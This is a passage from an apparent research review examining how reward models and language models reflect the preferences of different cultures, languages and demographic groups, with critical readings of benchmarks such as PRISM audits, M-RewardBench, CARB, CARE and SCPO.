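*Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) audited nine reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. The researchers used PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people rated chatbots' answers to their own prompts, and converted the ratings into pairwise comparisons. For each reward model, they calculated every group's agreement with the model and the gap between the highest and lowest figures. The table shows how these gaps, in percentage points, varied across the nine models.

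| Characteristic | Smallest gap | Median gap | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 7.8 | 10.1 | 16.1 |
| English proficiency | 4.2 | 7.4 | 11.1 |
| Ethnicity | 3.5 | 6.0 | 8.4 |
| Location | 2.7 | 5.8 | 8.1 |
| Age | 1.0 | 4.4 | 5.4 |
| Gender | 0.8 | 2.3 | 5.6 |

The large gaps for religion may partly reflect chance, because some of the groups are tiny. PRISM includes three Sikhs, five Hindus, six followers of folk religions and ten Buddhists. A rough calculation from the group sizes suggests that even if a model agreed equally with everyone, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 7 points by religion. For location, where every group has at least 43 people, chance would produce a gap of about 2 or 3 points. Eight of the nine models had location gaps above 5 points, so most of these gaps are probably real.

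Preference data seems to affect the size of the gaps. Two of the reward models started from the same Mistral model but learned from different data, and their location gaps were 8.1 and 5.1 points.

Even a real gap doesn't show that a model applies another group's norms, because PRISM's participants judged different answers. People in one region may have asked questions whose answers were harder to rank. Rating habits could also contribute. Li and colleagues' formula counts a tie as a preference for the second answer, so a reward model will match ties only about half the time. Suppose a model agrees with two groups equally, on 65% of the pairs that people rated differently. If ties make up 5% of the first group's pairs and 25% of the second's, the measured agreement is 64% for the first group and 61% for the second. Participants in Africa rated answers 71 out of 100 on average and those in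 the Middle East rated them 61, so the groups may well have used the scale differently.

### Whose opinions get high scores

The size of a gap also doesn't show which groups a model favours. To find out, Li and colleagues had language models such as GPT-4o play a member of each group and answer controversial questions, for example whether internet gambling should be legal. A reward model then scored the answers.

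Average scores by location were highest for the United States (−5.30) and the rest of Northern America (−5.34), and lowest for the Middle East (−6.06) and Latin America (−6.10). If the scores follow the Bradley-Terry formula, the difference of 0.80 between the United States and Latin America means that the "American" answer would be chosen over the "Latin American" one about 69% of the time. Non-religious and agnostic roles scored higher than any religious one. Asia scored slightly higher than Europe and clearly higher than Britain and Australia, so the results don't fit a simple contrast between the West and the rest of the world.

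Nobody from these groups wrote or judged the answers. The reward model may disfavour Latin American opinions, or GPT-4o may caricature Latin Americans more crudely than it does people from the United States.

Li and colleagues interpret reward models' scores on CIVICS, a dataset of public statements by governments and organisations, as support for regional bias. But Canadian and Australian statements scored lowest and Italian ones highest, which is hard to reconcile with Northern America's high scores in the role-playing test. Bradley-Terry training also determines only the differences between scores for answers to the same prompt, so average scores for statements on different subjects may not be comparable.

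*Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) uses real survey responses instead of the role-playing. It converts a reward model's scores for the possible answers to a survey question into a distribution of opinions, and compares this with how each demographic group answered. On OpinionQA, a set of questions from American surveys, ranking the groups by how closely they matched the model gave a similar order for every reward model, so a developer could not expect to serve a poorly represented group better just by switching to another of these models. OpinionQA covers only the United States, so it cannot show whether reward models match Americans' opinions better than those of other nationalities.

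### Accuracy outside English

The standard multilingual test of reward models is M-RewardBench, by Gureja and colleagues. It contains about 2,870 pairs of answers covering chat, safety and reasoning. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) describes it as a human-validated translation of an English benchmark into 22 other languages. The labels come from the English version, so the same answer counts as better in every language, and a reward model that applied American preferences everywhere could get a perfect score.

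M-RewardBench is still a useful measure of accuracy, and good reward models do well on it. *mR3* (2025) reports that a 49-billion-parameter multilingual model from the Nemotron family scored 89.6% on the English original and 89.0% on the translations. According to *CroCo* (2026), newer reward models beat the ones first tested on M-RewardBench.

Accuracy can fall much further with other models and tests. The Nemotron model scored 68.4% on IndoPref, a set of preferences in Indonesian, although those pairs may be harder. *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested an older model, ArmoRM-8B, on its own translations of the English benchmark. ArmoRM-8B scored 90.4% in English, 80.1% in Spanish and 69.6% in Chinese.

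Hong and colleagues tested whether a reward model judges answers in a language more accurately when trained on data in that language than when trained on English data. They machine-translated about 86,000 English preference pairs into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese, and trained a separate reward model on each version, including the English original. The table shows the accuracy of the English-trained model and the model trained in the language of the test when both started from Llama 3.2 3B.

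| Test language | Training language | Chat | Reasoning | Average of all categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | Spanish | 79.1% | 65.5% | 75.0% |
| Spanish | English | 86.3% | 72.4% | 79.3% |
| Italian | Italian | 75.4% | 65.7% | 73.0% |
| Italian | English | 83.0% | 75.1% | 79.0% |
| Korean | Korean | 69.6% | 60.1% | 67.3% |
| Korean | English | 69.8% | 73.0% | 71.6% |
| Chinese | Chinese | 68.7% | 52.6% | 65.6% |
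| Chinese | English | 54.7% | 79.3% | 70.2% |

The English-trained model had the higher average in every language, including when Hong and colleagues started from Qwen2.5 3B. They attribute this to English training doing the least damage to what a multilingual model has already learned. Machine translation is another possible cause, since it may have introduced errors into the other reward models' training data. Such errors could be especially harmful in reasoning tasks, where one wrong term can make a correct solution look incorrect.

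This is good evidence that preference data in English can teach a model to recognise mistakes in other languages. It tells us little about norms, because the labels for both training and testing came from English data, so the preferences of Korean readers, for example, had no influence on the result. In chat, the category where taste probably matters most, English training reduced accuracy in Chinese by 14 points with Llama and 11 with Qwen. That might reflect a difference in preferences, but the Chinese labels also came from English data, so the drop cannot be evidence of what Chinese readers want.

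*MENLO* (2025) comes closer to local judgement, using human ratings of how native-like the answers are in 6,423 pairs across 47 language varieties. AI judges without special training agreed with these ratings less than human annotators did. *Lost in Translation* (2026) extends multilingual testing to models that judge answers about images, but it again translates existing benchmarks.

### CARB and cultural fit

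Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, built a benchmark called CARB in which the right answer does depend on the culture. It has 8,576 prompts in Arabic, Chinese, English, German, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Spanish, Thai and Vietnamese. The researchers treat each language as one culture, so Spain shares a category with Mexico, and Saudi Arabia with Iraq and Jordan. The prompts cover four domains:

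- everyday cultural knowledge, such as etiquette
- values, based on the World Values Survey
- safety, mainly responses to toxic text
- language, such as idioms and proverbs

For each prompt, the reward model has to pick the one suitable answer out of four. In an item about Chinese etiquette, the prompt explains that there are many misconceptions and asks which statement is true. The four options are, in summary:

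1. Tipping is demeaning, because it is something a superior does to an inferior.
2. Tipping is a common way to recognise good service and show respect.
3. Hosts are expected to give departing guests a small present.
4. Generous tipping is seen in many social settings as appreciation of good service.

Option 1 counts as correct. A reward model that scores the options 2.1, 1.4, 0.8 and 2.4 fails the item, even though it ranks the correct option above two of the others. It may have applied an American custom to China, or it may just give higher scores to longer and warmer answers, since option 4 is about twice as long as option 1 in the Chinese text.

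To write unsuitable answers for CARB, Zhang and colleagues gave language models reference material about a different culture. CARB's accuracy figures don't distinguish between wrong choices, but researchers could sort them by the culture behind each answer to see whether a reward model's errors lean towards, say, American customs.

The table shows results for four of the leading models. Qwen3-235B and GPT-4.1 are general language models that compared the answers in words, and the other two are conventional reward models that give each answer a score. Random guessing would score 25%.

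| Model | Average | English | German | Chinese | Arabic | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 76.5% | 71.5% | 83.4% | 81.4% | 69.9% | 78.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.9% | 71.5% | 85.3% | 78.3% | 70.4% | 73.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 73.0% | 75.9% | 78.1% | 74.9% | 67.6% | 69.9% |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 71.0% | 77.5% | 75.3% | 71.9% | 66.9% | 64.3% |

The two general models did worse in English than in most other languages, partly because the English items offered several almost equally good answers. INF-ORM, however, did best in English, so the effect of language depends on the model as well as the items.

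All models did fairly well on safety, and values were the hardest domain. In one values item, the model must play a Japanese person who rates, from 1 to 10, the claim that science and technology make life healthier, easier and more comfortable. Japan's figure in the survey data is 8, so strong agreement is correct and the three sceptical answers are wrong. But many Japanese people may be sceptical, and a reward model that passes such items has learned the typical national opinion, which isn't necessarily what a particular Japanese user wants.

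The etiquette answer also comes from a reference text rather than a vote, in this case the Cultural Atlas, an Australian website that describes cultures for outsiders. Student annotators checked a sample of items using reference material and back-translations. The paper's main text reports agreement of over 80%, but its appendix gives 72% on whether the "correct" answers were suitable. With labels this debatable, even an ideal reward model might score well below 100%.

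### Whether CARB predicts training results

Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models that score well on CARB also help produce better assistants. They had four small language models write 16 answers to each question in three tests of cultural and regional knowledge. Each of 20 reward models then selected the answers it scored highest. Across the 12 combinations of language model and test, the rank correlation between a reward model's CARB score and the quality of the answers it selected averaged 0.66, compared with 0.27 for M-RewardBench scores.

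The second figure is probably too low. The appendix lists different results for the same reward models in the two comparisons, even though the quality of their picks cannot depend on the benchmark. On one test, one reward model ranks second in one list and twelfth in the other. Using the CARB list's results for both benchmarks gives averages of 0.66 and 0.49.

In another experiment, the researchers trained the same assistant separately with each of 17 reward models. CARB scores explained more than 60% of the variation in the assistants' results, while M-RewardBench scores explained less than 10%. Much of this difference comes from one reward model, which scored 31% on M-RewardBench. Without it, M-RewardBench would explain about 35% of the variation on BLEnD, one of the tests of cultural knowledge. CARB still looks like the better predictor, but by a smaller margin than the paper suggests.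 It also mainly predicts whether an assistant will get local facts right, since GPT-4o graded the open-ended answers against reference answers.

### Cultural content and surface cues

A reward model could pass many CARB items by matching the country in the question to the country in the answer. To test for such shortcuts, Zhang and colleagues took 100 knowledge items each in Arabic, Chinese and Spanish and altered the correct answers. One of these answers described Chinese people as valuing collectivism and harmony. The researchers made four separate changes:

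- They reversed the idea, so that Chinese people valued individualism and independence.
- They removed the cultural label, so that "people" valued collectivism.
- They translated the answer into Spanish but left the question in Chinese.
- They reworded the answer without changing its meaning.

A model that responds to cultural content should change its score most after the first alteration. Only three of the ten models tested did so, all of them among the stronger ones. The other seven changed their scores more after the surface changes. Think-as-Locals, the training method the paper proposes as a remedy, trains the model to write out cultural criteria before it judges.

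The result is worrying, but some of these surface changes matter. Many people who ask a question in Chinese cannot read a Spanish answer, and removing the label makes it less clear who the answer describes. The paper acknowledges both problems. A model also needs little cultural understanding to pass the test, because the idea that Chinese people are collectivist is a familiar generalisation.

Language can affect scores even when the content stays the same. In a test with translated answers, Zhang and colleagues found that two reward models built on Llama and Gemma favoured English, while one built on Qwen was most consistent when the prompt was in Chinese. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, which examines AI judges and four reward models, reports a bias in favour of languages with less training data. If all answers in a language are scored too high or too low by the same amount, the error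 matters only if a developer compares answers across languages or applies one cut-off to all of them.

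## Training experiments with feedback from more populations

Reward models usually differ in several ways at once, including the base model, the training text and the raters, so it is hard to tell why a model agrees more with one population than another. Experiments that change only the feedback come closer to showing its effect.

### Different raters, same answers

In a study presented at the 2026 AAAI conference, Ali and colleagues asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate a chatbot's answers to prompts about gender. Each person rated five answers for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. The researchers used a model without safety filtering and sometimes told it to answer as, for example, an empathetic person or someone who believes in patriarchy, so the answers varied a good deal.

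They then trained seven small language models on different versions of the ratings. When they compared groups of raters, they used the same number of ratings from each group. GPT-4o mini scored the trained models' answers. The table shows the average differences in percentage points.

| What changed | Comparison | Difference after training |
|---|---|---|
| Raters' gender | Women rather than men | 3.5 less toxic |
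| Raters' politics | Liberals rather than conservatives | 4.9 more emotionally aware |
| Raters' ethnicity | White rather than Black raters | 4.6 more emotionally aware |
| Rating scale | Five points rather than two | 4.4 less toxic |
| Disagreement | Every rating rather than a majority vote | 8.4 less toxic |
| Training method | DPO rather than GRPO | 13.9 less toxic, 5.5 more emotionally aware |

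(GRPO, or Group Relative Policy Optimization, is a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same prompt.)

Ali and colleagues conclude that technical choices mattered more than who the raters were. The training method and the handling of disagreement did matter more, but the rating scale mattered about as much as the raters did. Its effect sounds larger in the paper because they report it as a 22% improvement and the demographic effects in percentage points. They varied one factor at a time, so the results can't show whether the best scale depends on who is rating.

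They interpret the result for disagreement as evidence that disagreement contains useful information. But averaging each answer's ratings, which also hides disagreement, reduced toxicity by 22.9 points, almost as much as keeping every rating (24.2). Using one randomly chosen rating reduced it by only 14.6. We would expect the same pattern if much of the disagreement were noise, because averaging reduces noise.

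A better score from GPT-4o mini also doesn't mean that a model serves everyone better. Black raters found the original answers more emotionally aware than White raters did, yet models trained on Black raters' ratings scored lower. GPT-4o mini's scores may be closer to White raters' idea of emotional awareness. None of the training runs compared American with German raters, so the study shows that a group's ratings can change a model, but it doesn't show how much nationality matters.

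### Preferences from native speakers

*CARE* (Guo, Naous and colleagues, 2025) tested feedback from three cultures. Its dataset has 3,490 culture-specific questions, mostly about Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture, and about 31,700 judged answers. Two Chinese, two Arab and five Japanese native speakers rated answers from nine language models on a 1-to-10 scale for how well they suited the culture. The highest- and lowest-rated answers to each question formed a training pair.

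The researchers trained four models on these pairs using DPO and tested them on 150 new questions per culture. GPT-4o scored the answers out of 10 by comparing them with human-written ones. Its scores had a correlation of 0.93 with native speakers' scores.

| Model | Chinese, before and after | Arab, before and after | Japanese, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7.29 → 7.61 | 4.62 → 5.06 | 3.78 → 3.98 |
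| Gemma 2 9B | 6.49 → 6.90 | 5.33 → 5.85 | 5.09 → 5.28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.78 → 4.89 | 3.30 → 3.87 | 2.63 → 3.11 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.53 → 3.61 | 2.11 → 2.39 | 2.34 → 2.35 |

The average gain was 0.48 points for Chinese culture, 0.45 for Arab culture and 0.22 for Japanese culture.

Guo and colleagues say that models that started with more cultural knowledge gained more. The table only partly supports this. Mistral, the weakest model, gained the least, but Llama, the second weakest, gained the most in all three cultures. A further experiment used versions of these models that had already been trained further on Japanese text. CARE then raised Mistral's score by 0.40 points instead of 0.01, but it helped Llama and Gemma less than before. Training on ordinary Japanese text itself raised scores by 1 to 3 points, far more than the preference data did.

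In 10 of the 12 combinations of model and culture, training on CARE worked better than training on any of the general preference datasets tested. The translated general datasets had 3 to 17 times as many pairs as CARE in Arabic and Japanese, although the paper gives this range for the general datasets as a whole. The Chinese versions were only slightly larger than CARE, and the human-rated HelpSteer3 data were smaller.

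This comparison also changes both the raters and the questions. CARE's training questions resemble the test questions, so it might have done better even with foreign raters. Another baseline in the paper, MAPO, comes closer to separating the two effects because it used CARE's questions but took its preferences from a model instead of native speakers. By a rough calculation from the published scores, MAPO produced an average gain of 0.27 points, compared with 0.38 for the native speakers' ratings. Much of the benefit may therefore come from training on cultural questions.

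Many of the questions are also about facts. The native Japanese speakers immediately knew the answer to only 17% of the questions about topics such as local foods and places. Guo and colleagues deliberately left out highly sensitive topics, on which people would disagree. The gains therefore show that a model can learn what is customary in Japan, but they provide little evidence about what it should do when Japanese and American users want different answers.

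Trained models also usually did better on BLEnD and INCLUDE, two other tests of cultural knowledge with questions written in the local language, though not on the Arabic part of INCLUDE.

### Learning from disagreement with a global model

Collecting new data for every country is expensive. Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, instead adapt an existing reward model to each country's share of PRISM, the dataset of 1,500 people's ratings. Their method, SCPO, has four steps:

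1. A general-purpose "global" reward model scores both answers in each pair.
2. A filter removes the pairs on which the global model already agrees with the country's rater.
3. Each remaining pair gets a weight, which is smaller the more strongly the global model disagrees with the rater.
4. The global model trains further on these pairs, with each pair's Bradley-Terry loss multiplied by its weight.

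The weight is

W = min(e^((r(chosen) − r(rejected)) / β), 1)

where r is the global model's score and β controls how quickly the weight falls. Suppose β = 1 and a rater in Chile prefers the softened verdict on the business plan. If the global model scores the softened answer 0.5 points below the blunt one, the pair gets a weight of 0.61. If the gap is 3 points, the weight is only 0.05.

This reverses the usual pattern, in which a reward model learns most from the pairs it gets most badly wrong. The table shows how strongly each pair pushes the two scores apart at the start of training, with 1 as the maximum.

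| Global model's gap against the rater's choice | Ordinary training | With the weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| 3 points | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Oh and colleagues reason that a mild disagreement probably reflects a subtle cultural difference, while a strong one may be an error or an extreme opinion. This may often be right, but their approach would almost ignore the most distinctive preferences of a country whose norms differ greatly from the global model's.

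They tested the method on seven countries, using a small reward model from OpenAssistant. The table shows how often each version agreed with raters from the country left out of the training data.

| Country | Global model | Ordinary further training | SCPO | SCPO, tuned settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chile | 54.5% | 60.0% | 61.1% | 59.9% |
| South Africa | 64.1% | 61.8% | 60.4% | 64.2% |
| New Zealand | 56.6% | 62.6% | 61.9% | 62.3% |
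| Australia | 59.6% | 59.9% | 59.2% | 60.3% |
| Mexico | 51.6% | 60.9% | 67.7% | 63.4% |
| Israel | 63.0% | 66.0% | 64.3% | 67.8% |
| Canada | 60.4% | 63.6% | 64.5% | 66.1% |
| Average | 58.6% | 62.1% | 62.7% | 63.4% |

The "up to 7 points" in the abstract is the result for Mexico. On average, SCPO beat ordinary training on the same country's ratings by about 1 point, while ordinary training added 3.6 points. With a larger reward model, Tülu 3, the best version of SCPO beat ordinary training by only 0.15 points. The test groups were also small, with about 15% of each country's participants kept for testing, which would be four or five people in a country with 30 participants.

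Choosing pairs by disagreement and weighting them gave 63.7%, compared with 60.3% for a random selection of the same size. Filtering without weighting gave 46.9%, which is worse than guessing. Every pair left after filtering contradicted the global model, so the new model learned to contradict it even where the country's raters agreed with it.

The most relevant pairs for local norms are the ones on which raters disagreed with the global model. Ordinary training matched the raters on 27% of these pairs, SCPO on 41%, and SCPO with tuned settings on 29%. Oh and colleagues warn that a high match rate on these pairs can indicate bias, and some of the raters' choices are surely mistakes. Still, the version with the best overall accuracy missed most of the choices that distinguished the country's raters from the global model.

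SCPO also did well on GlobalOpinionQA, a set of international survey questions. The match between its scores and people's answers rose from about 83% to 92% or more in Chile, Mexico and Canada, but fell slightly in Australia. Oh and colleagues selected these four countries by leaving out two where SCPO had done worse than ordinary training. In this test, they compared SCPO with the global model, not with ordinary training. All the preference data were in English.

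### Teaching reward models to look for norms

A reward model might judge more like local people if it first worked out what matters to them. Zhang and colleagues, whose CARB benchmark found that many reward models respond more to surface cues than to cultural content, trained models to do this with a method called Think-as-Locals. The model writes criteria for judging two answers, such as whether a gift suits the occasion, and then picks one. Its reward during training has two parts:

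- It gets +1 for picking the right answer and −1 for picking the wrong one.
- It gets a bonus if its written criteria make the right verdict more probable than it would be without them.

The training data included CARE and HelpSteer3 as well as new examples. On the Arabic, Chinese and Japanese parts of CARB, accuracy rose from 62.6% to 78.8% for a model with 7 billion parameters and from 71.4% to 84.3% for one with 32 billion. On M-RewardBench, the translated test of general quality, both models gained about 3 points.

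The training data probably account for most of the improvement on CARB. RM-R1, another method for training reward models to reason, reached 75.5% when Zhang and colleagues used it to retrain a 7-billion-parameter model on their data. That leaves about 3 points attributable to the new reward design. The bonus also does not check whether local people would recognise the criteria, so a stereotype that leads to the right verdict is rewarded as much as a real insight.

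Criteria are harder to find when nobody mentions the norm. *CRISP* took about 1,600 norms from existing datasets and used GPT-5.5 to build everyday situations around them. One AI agent tried to solve each situation without seeing the norm, and another checked whether the situation contained enough clues without giving the norm away. Other agents revised the situations that failed, for up to five rounds. This produced 4,192 situations from 19 cultures.

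In one example, colleagues in Germany give someone a farewell present. The custom there is to open it in front of the givers, but the story omits this. General reward models gave a higher score to a warm reply that suggested opening it later in private, while the CRISP reward model gave a higher score to opening it on the spot.

The researchers collected answers from ten language models, had GPT-5.6 Sol score the answers against the hidden norm, and trained the reward model on the results. They then used the reward model to train three assistants. The table shows scores on the researchers' own test, NormCompass (from 1 to 5), and on CultureForest, a separate benchmark.

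| Assistant | NormCompass, before and after | CultureForest, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 3.27 → 3.69 | 56.2 → 57.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 3.71 → 3.95 | 60.1 → 60.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled 7B | 2.29 → 3.02 | 39.9 → 51.8 |

The results on CultureForest are more informative than those on NormCompass, because GPT-5.6 Sol marked NormCompass and also labelled the training data. The Qwen models improved little or not at all on CultureForest. The DeepSeek model improved a lot, though partly because it produced fewer badly formatted answers. Training with a general reward model did much worse on this benchmark and cut Qwen3 4B's score to 24.0. Adding a second reward for explanations that identified the relevant norm raised the same model's score to 60.3.

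All three assistants also improved by 4.5 to 7.1 points on CulShield, a separate yes-or-no test of cultural knowledge. The general reward model raised these scores too, by 2.8 to 5.9 points, so part of the gain probably doesn't depend on cultural training data.

People had little part in this work. Two annotators scored 100 answers to check GPT-5.6 Sol's scores, and they could see the norm each answer was supposed to follow. Their agreement with its scores shows that GPT-5.6 Sol can apply a written rule, but not that people in the 19 cultures accept the rule or would prefer those answers.

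### Training compared with naming the country

| Method | Source of the training judgements | Gains on other tests | Compared with a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ali and colleagues | 1,095 people in two countries | Not tested | No |
| CARE | Nine native speakers | Yes, on most | Yes, with role-play |
| SCPO | PRISM participants in each country | Yes, in three of four countries | No |
| Think-as-Locals | CARE, HelpSteer3 and new data | About 3 points | No |
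| CRISP | GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes on CulShield, mixed on CultureForest | Yes, the prompt names the culture |

Instead of training a model on this feedback, a developer could tell the assistant where the user lives. Guo and colleagues tested a similar approach by asking models to answer in a role. Averaged over the four models and three cultures, role-play raised scores by 0.07 points, training on CARE by 0.38 and the two together by 0.44. The effect of role-play varied widely. It cut Gemma's score on Arab culture by 1.26 points but raised Qwen's score on Chinese culture to 7.94, above the 7.61 achieved by training. A prompt may be enough for a model that already knows a culture well.

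The CRISP experiments offer a stricter comparison because they named the country when testing the assistants both before and after training. Any gain was therefore in addition to the effect of naming the country. For the two Qwen models, this gain was clear on NormCompass but hardly visible on CultureForest.

More elaborate prompting can also help. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (Dao-Sy, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) describes DISCA, a method that uses disagreement between simulated people to adjust a model's choices. It needs no training and no human data from the target country. On a test of moral preferences in 20 countries, it brought all seven models closer to human answers and reduced the mismatch by 10–24% for six of them.

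An average score can hide how poorly a prompt represents differences within a culture. Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, collected value surveys and answers to practical questions from more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Naming the culture in the prompt brought language models closer to these people's values, but the simulated answers varied less than the real ones and reflected some subgroups more than others. Telling a model that its user is Japanese may move its answers towards a typical Japanese answer and away from what many Japanese people want.

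More preference data would not necessarily solve this. Yao and colleagues point out that people may prefer an answer because it is fluent or helpful, regardless of the values it expresses, and that people with different priorities can give the same advice. For example, two people might both tell a friend to take a job near home, one out of duty to ageing parents and the other to save money. A model trained only on their advice could not predict which of them would change that advice if the parents moved away. Yao and colleagues therefore asked participants to state their priorities along with their answers.

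## What the behaviour of finished models shows

Few developers publish their raters' choices, so outsiders usually have to infer the raters' influence from a finished assistant's answers. This is hard because different causes can lead to the same answer. An assistant that answers like an American may have learned to do so from American raters, from American web pages or from example answers that another chatbot wrote.

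### Early comparisons with world opinion

*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) introduced GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 multiple-choice questions from the World Values Survey and the Pew Research Center's international surveys. The paper compared the probability that an Anthropic model gave each option with the share of people in each country who chose it. Its similarity score is 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon distance between the two distributions, so identical distributions score 1.

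One question was whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important. The model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, while 41% of Americans and 83% of Russians chose it. If these were the only two options, the similarity would be about 0.55 for Americans and 0.22 for Russians (using base-2 logarithms). The model was closer to American than to Russian opinion, but not very close to either.

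Across all questions, the model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not make its answers most similar to those of speakers of these languages. Asking the model how someone from a particular country would respond worked better but could produce a caricature. By default, the model called sex between unmarried adults morally unacceptable 0.8% of the time, but this rose to 74% when it was asked to answer as a Russian. About 31% of Russians and about 31% of Americans gave that answer.

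In *Which Humans?*, Atari and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers from OpenAI's GPT to each World Values Survey question and measured how similar its average answers were to those of people in each country. Across 49 countries, this similarity fell as cultural distance from the United States increased, with a correlation of −0.70. GPT also resembled Western participants in a test of analytic and holistic thinking. Given "shampoo", "hair" and "beard", analytic thinkers tend to pair hair with beard, and holistic thinkers hair with shampoo. GPT's choices were closest to those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland.

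The correlation of −0.70 does not identify a cause. Similarity to GPT correlated even more strongly with national income and the UN's Human Development Index (0.85 for both), and richer countries differ from poorer ones in many ways, including how much text their people put online. Atari and colleagues think the training text is the most likely cause, but they did not test this.

Durmus and colleagues blame both the mostly English training text and the human feedback, which came mainly from North Americans. But they mention in a footnote that the amount of training on human feedback had no strong effect on whose opinions the model matched. This counts against feedback as the main cause, although a small amount of this training might be enough to produce the full effect.

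### Newer models and their home countries

*On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) compared newer models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, with survey answers from 66 countries and regions. On its scale, where 1 is a perfect match, DeepSeek-R1 scored about 0.90 for the United States and 0.89 for Chile, but only 0.79 for Egypt and Myanmar.

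They also calculated how well the average of all countries' answers matched each country. This average matched the United States about as well as DeepSeek-R1 did. A model that gave the world's average answers would look equally American, so closeness to American opinion is weak evidence of American raters. However, DeepSeek-R1 matched some rich countries better than the average did, and Egypt, Myanmar and Libya less well, so it still leaned towards richer countries.

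A developer's home country seems to make little difference. DeepSeek is a Chinese company, but its model followed a similar pattern to GPT-4's and did not match Chinese opinion especially well. *LLMs and Cultural Values* reports that models of every origin stayed close to the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan. In *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026), none of the three models tested was closest to the population of its country of origin. If each company's local raters largely determined its model's values, Chinese and American models should differ more. The similarity fits better with a shared source, such as web text or example answers from the same chatbots.

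### Why models keep mentioning Japan

*Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?* (Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados, 2026) tested eight models on 1,320 questions about culture, asked in each of 24 languages. A typical prompt told the model to choose a place and say what values shape family life there. Depending on the model, between 43% and 78% of answers referred to a country where the language of the prompt is official. Among other countries, five models referred most often to Japan, two to the United States, and one to both equally. Japan came up about 2,900 times in the 10,560 answers to English prompts.

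These results show which country a model uses as an example, but not whose values it applies. A model could mention Japan constantly and still describe it from a foreigner's point of view. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) suggests that something like this happens. It audited three leading models' advice on personal dilemmas in ten countries and found that the advice was generally more individualistic than local survey answers, most of all in Nigeria. The only exception was Japan, where the advice was more collectivistic. The paper attributes this to traditional stereotypes of Japan.

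### The language of the conversation

Prompt language had little useful effect in GlobalOpinionQA, but it does affect newer models. Liu, Kaneko and Chu found that prompting models in a country's own language brought answers closer to its people's opinions in more than 82% of their comparisons. For China, the average score across models rose from 0.81 to 0.84.

The change does not always follow local opinion. *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 14 political topics in 16 languages. For each topic and language, each model wrote passages supporting one side, passages supporting the other and passages meant to be neutral. A simple classifier learned to distinguish the two sides and then placed the neutral passages on a scale between them. The average position of these passages is the model's "neutral point".

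Excluding variation between individual passages, language accounted for 62% of the variation in the neutral point, topic for 26% and the choice of model for 12%. Almost all of the effect of language depended on the topic, so no language was consistently further to one side. The pattern was similar across models, which again suggests a shared source. That source could be the text available in each language or the study's own prompts, since every model received the same translation. The pattern matched countries' cultural values no better than chance.

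Anthropic's study *Claude's values across models and languages* (July 2026) found differences in manner as well as opinion. It analysed 309,815 conversations in which users gave Claude a subjective task, divided about equally among 20 languages and three Claude models. Claude labelled the values expressed in each conversation, and the researchers reduced these labels to four scales. They adjusted for the task, the topic and the values the user expressed.

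Claude was warmest in Hindi and Arabic and most focused on rigour in English and Russian. It also tended to be more deferential and briefer in Arabic. The researchers note that two people who ask about the same business plan in Hindi and Russian could get different impressions of its quality. Some of the apparent warmth may be ordinary courtesy, since the labelling system counted polite language as a sign of warmth and Arabic or Hindi may require more of it. The researchers do not know which parts of the training data cause the differences, or how much variation users want.

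Models can also vary too little between languages. *Lessons Without Borders?* (Wu and Piper, 2026) compared the morals that people and models drew from stories in 14 combinations of language and culture. Human evaluators preferred the models' morals, but those morals varied much less across languages than people's and drew on a narrower set of widely shared values. A model can therefore please raters in every country while leaving out much of what distinguishes one country's raters from another's.

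### Sensitivity to small changes in wording

Models' survey answers are unstable enough to cast doubt on many of these comparisons. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave five leading models 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA and changed only the format, either by reversing the order of the options or by asking for an option's number instead of its text. The answers often shifted by more than the typical difference between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

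How closely a model appears to match a population also depends on how researchers elicit its answers. In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovický (2026) measured the average squared difference between a Mistral model's answers and Americans' answers. When the model explained its reasoning and Libovický sampled many responses, the difference was 0.022, similar to the gap between two Western countries. When he took only the most probable response, it rose to 0.188, more than twice the largest gap between any two countries in the study (0.069, between Germany and Iran).

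This is a good reason to distrust a claim that a model is closest to one country, especially if the claim rests on a single question format. It is a weaker objection to results that average over many prompts. In the study of political neutrality, 88% of the total variation was between passages by the same model on the same topic in the same language. Amayuelas and colleagues attribute this to wording, but their prompts also asked for different genres and different aspects of the topic. Averaging ten passages would cut those 88 points to about 9, compared with 12 for language, topic and model together, so language could still have a detectable effect.

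Multiple-choice surveys may also exaggerate the problem. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) tested five wordings of each task and found that models' descriptions of their own values changed moderately, while their decisions in concrete scenarios were highly stable. The study of Claude uses real conversations instead of survey questions. But stable behaviour can come from any stage of training, so better measurement alone cannot reveal its cause.

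### Before and after post-training

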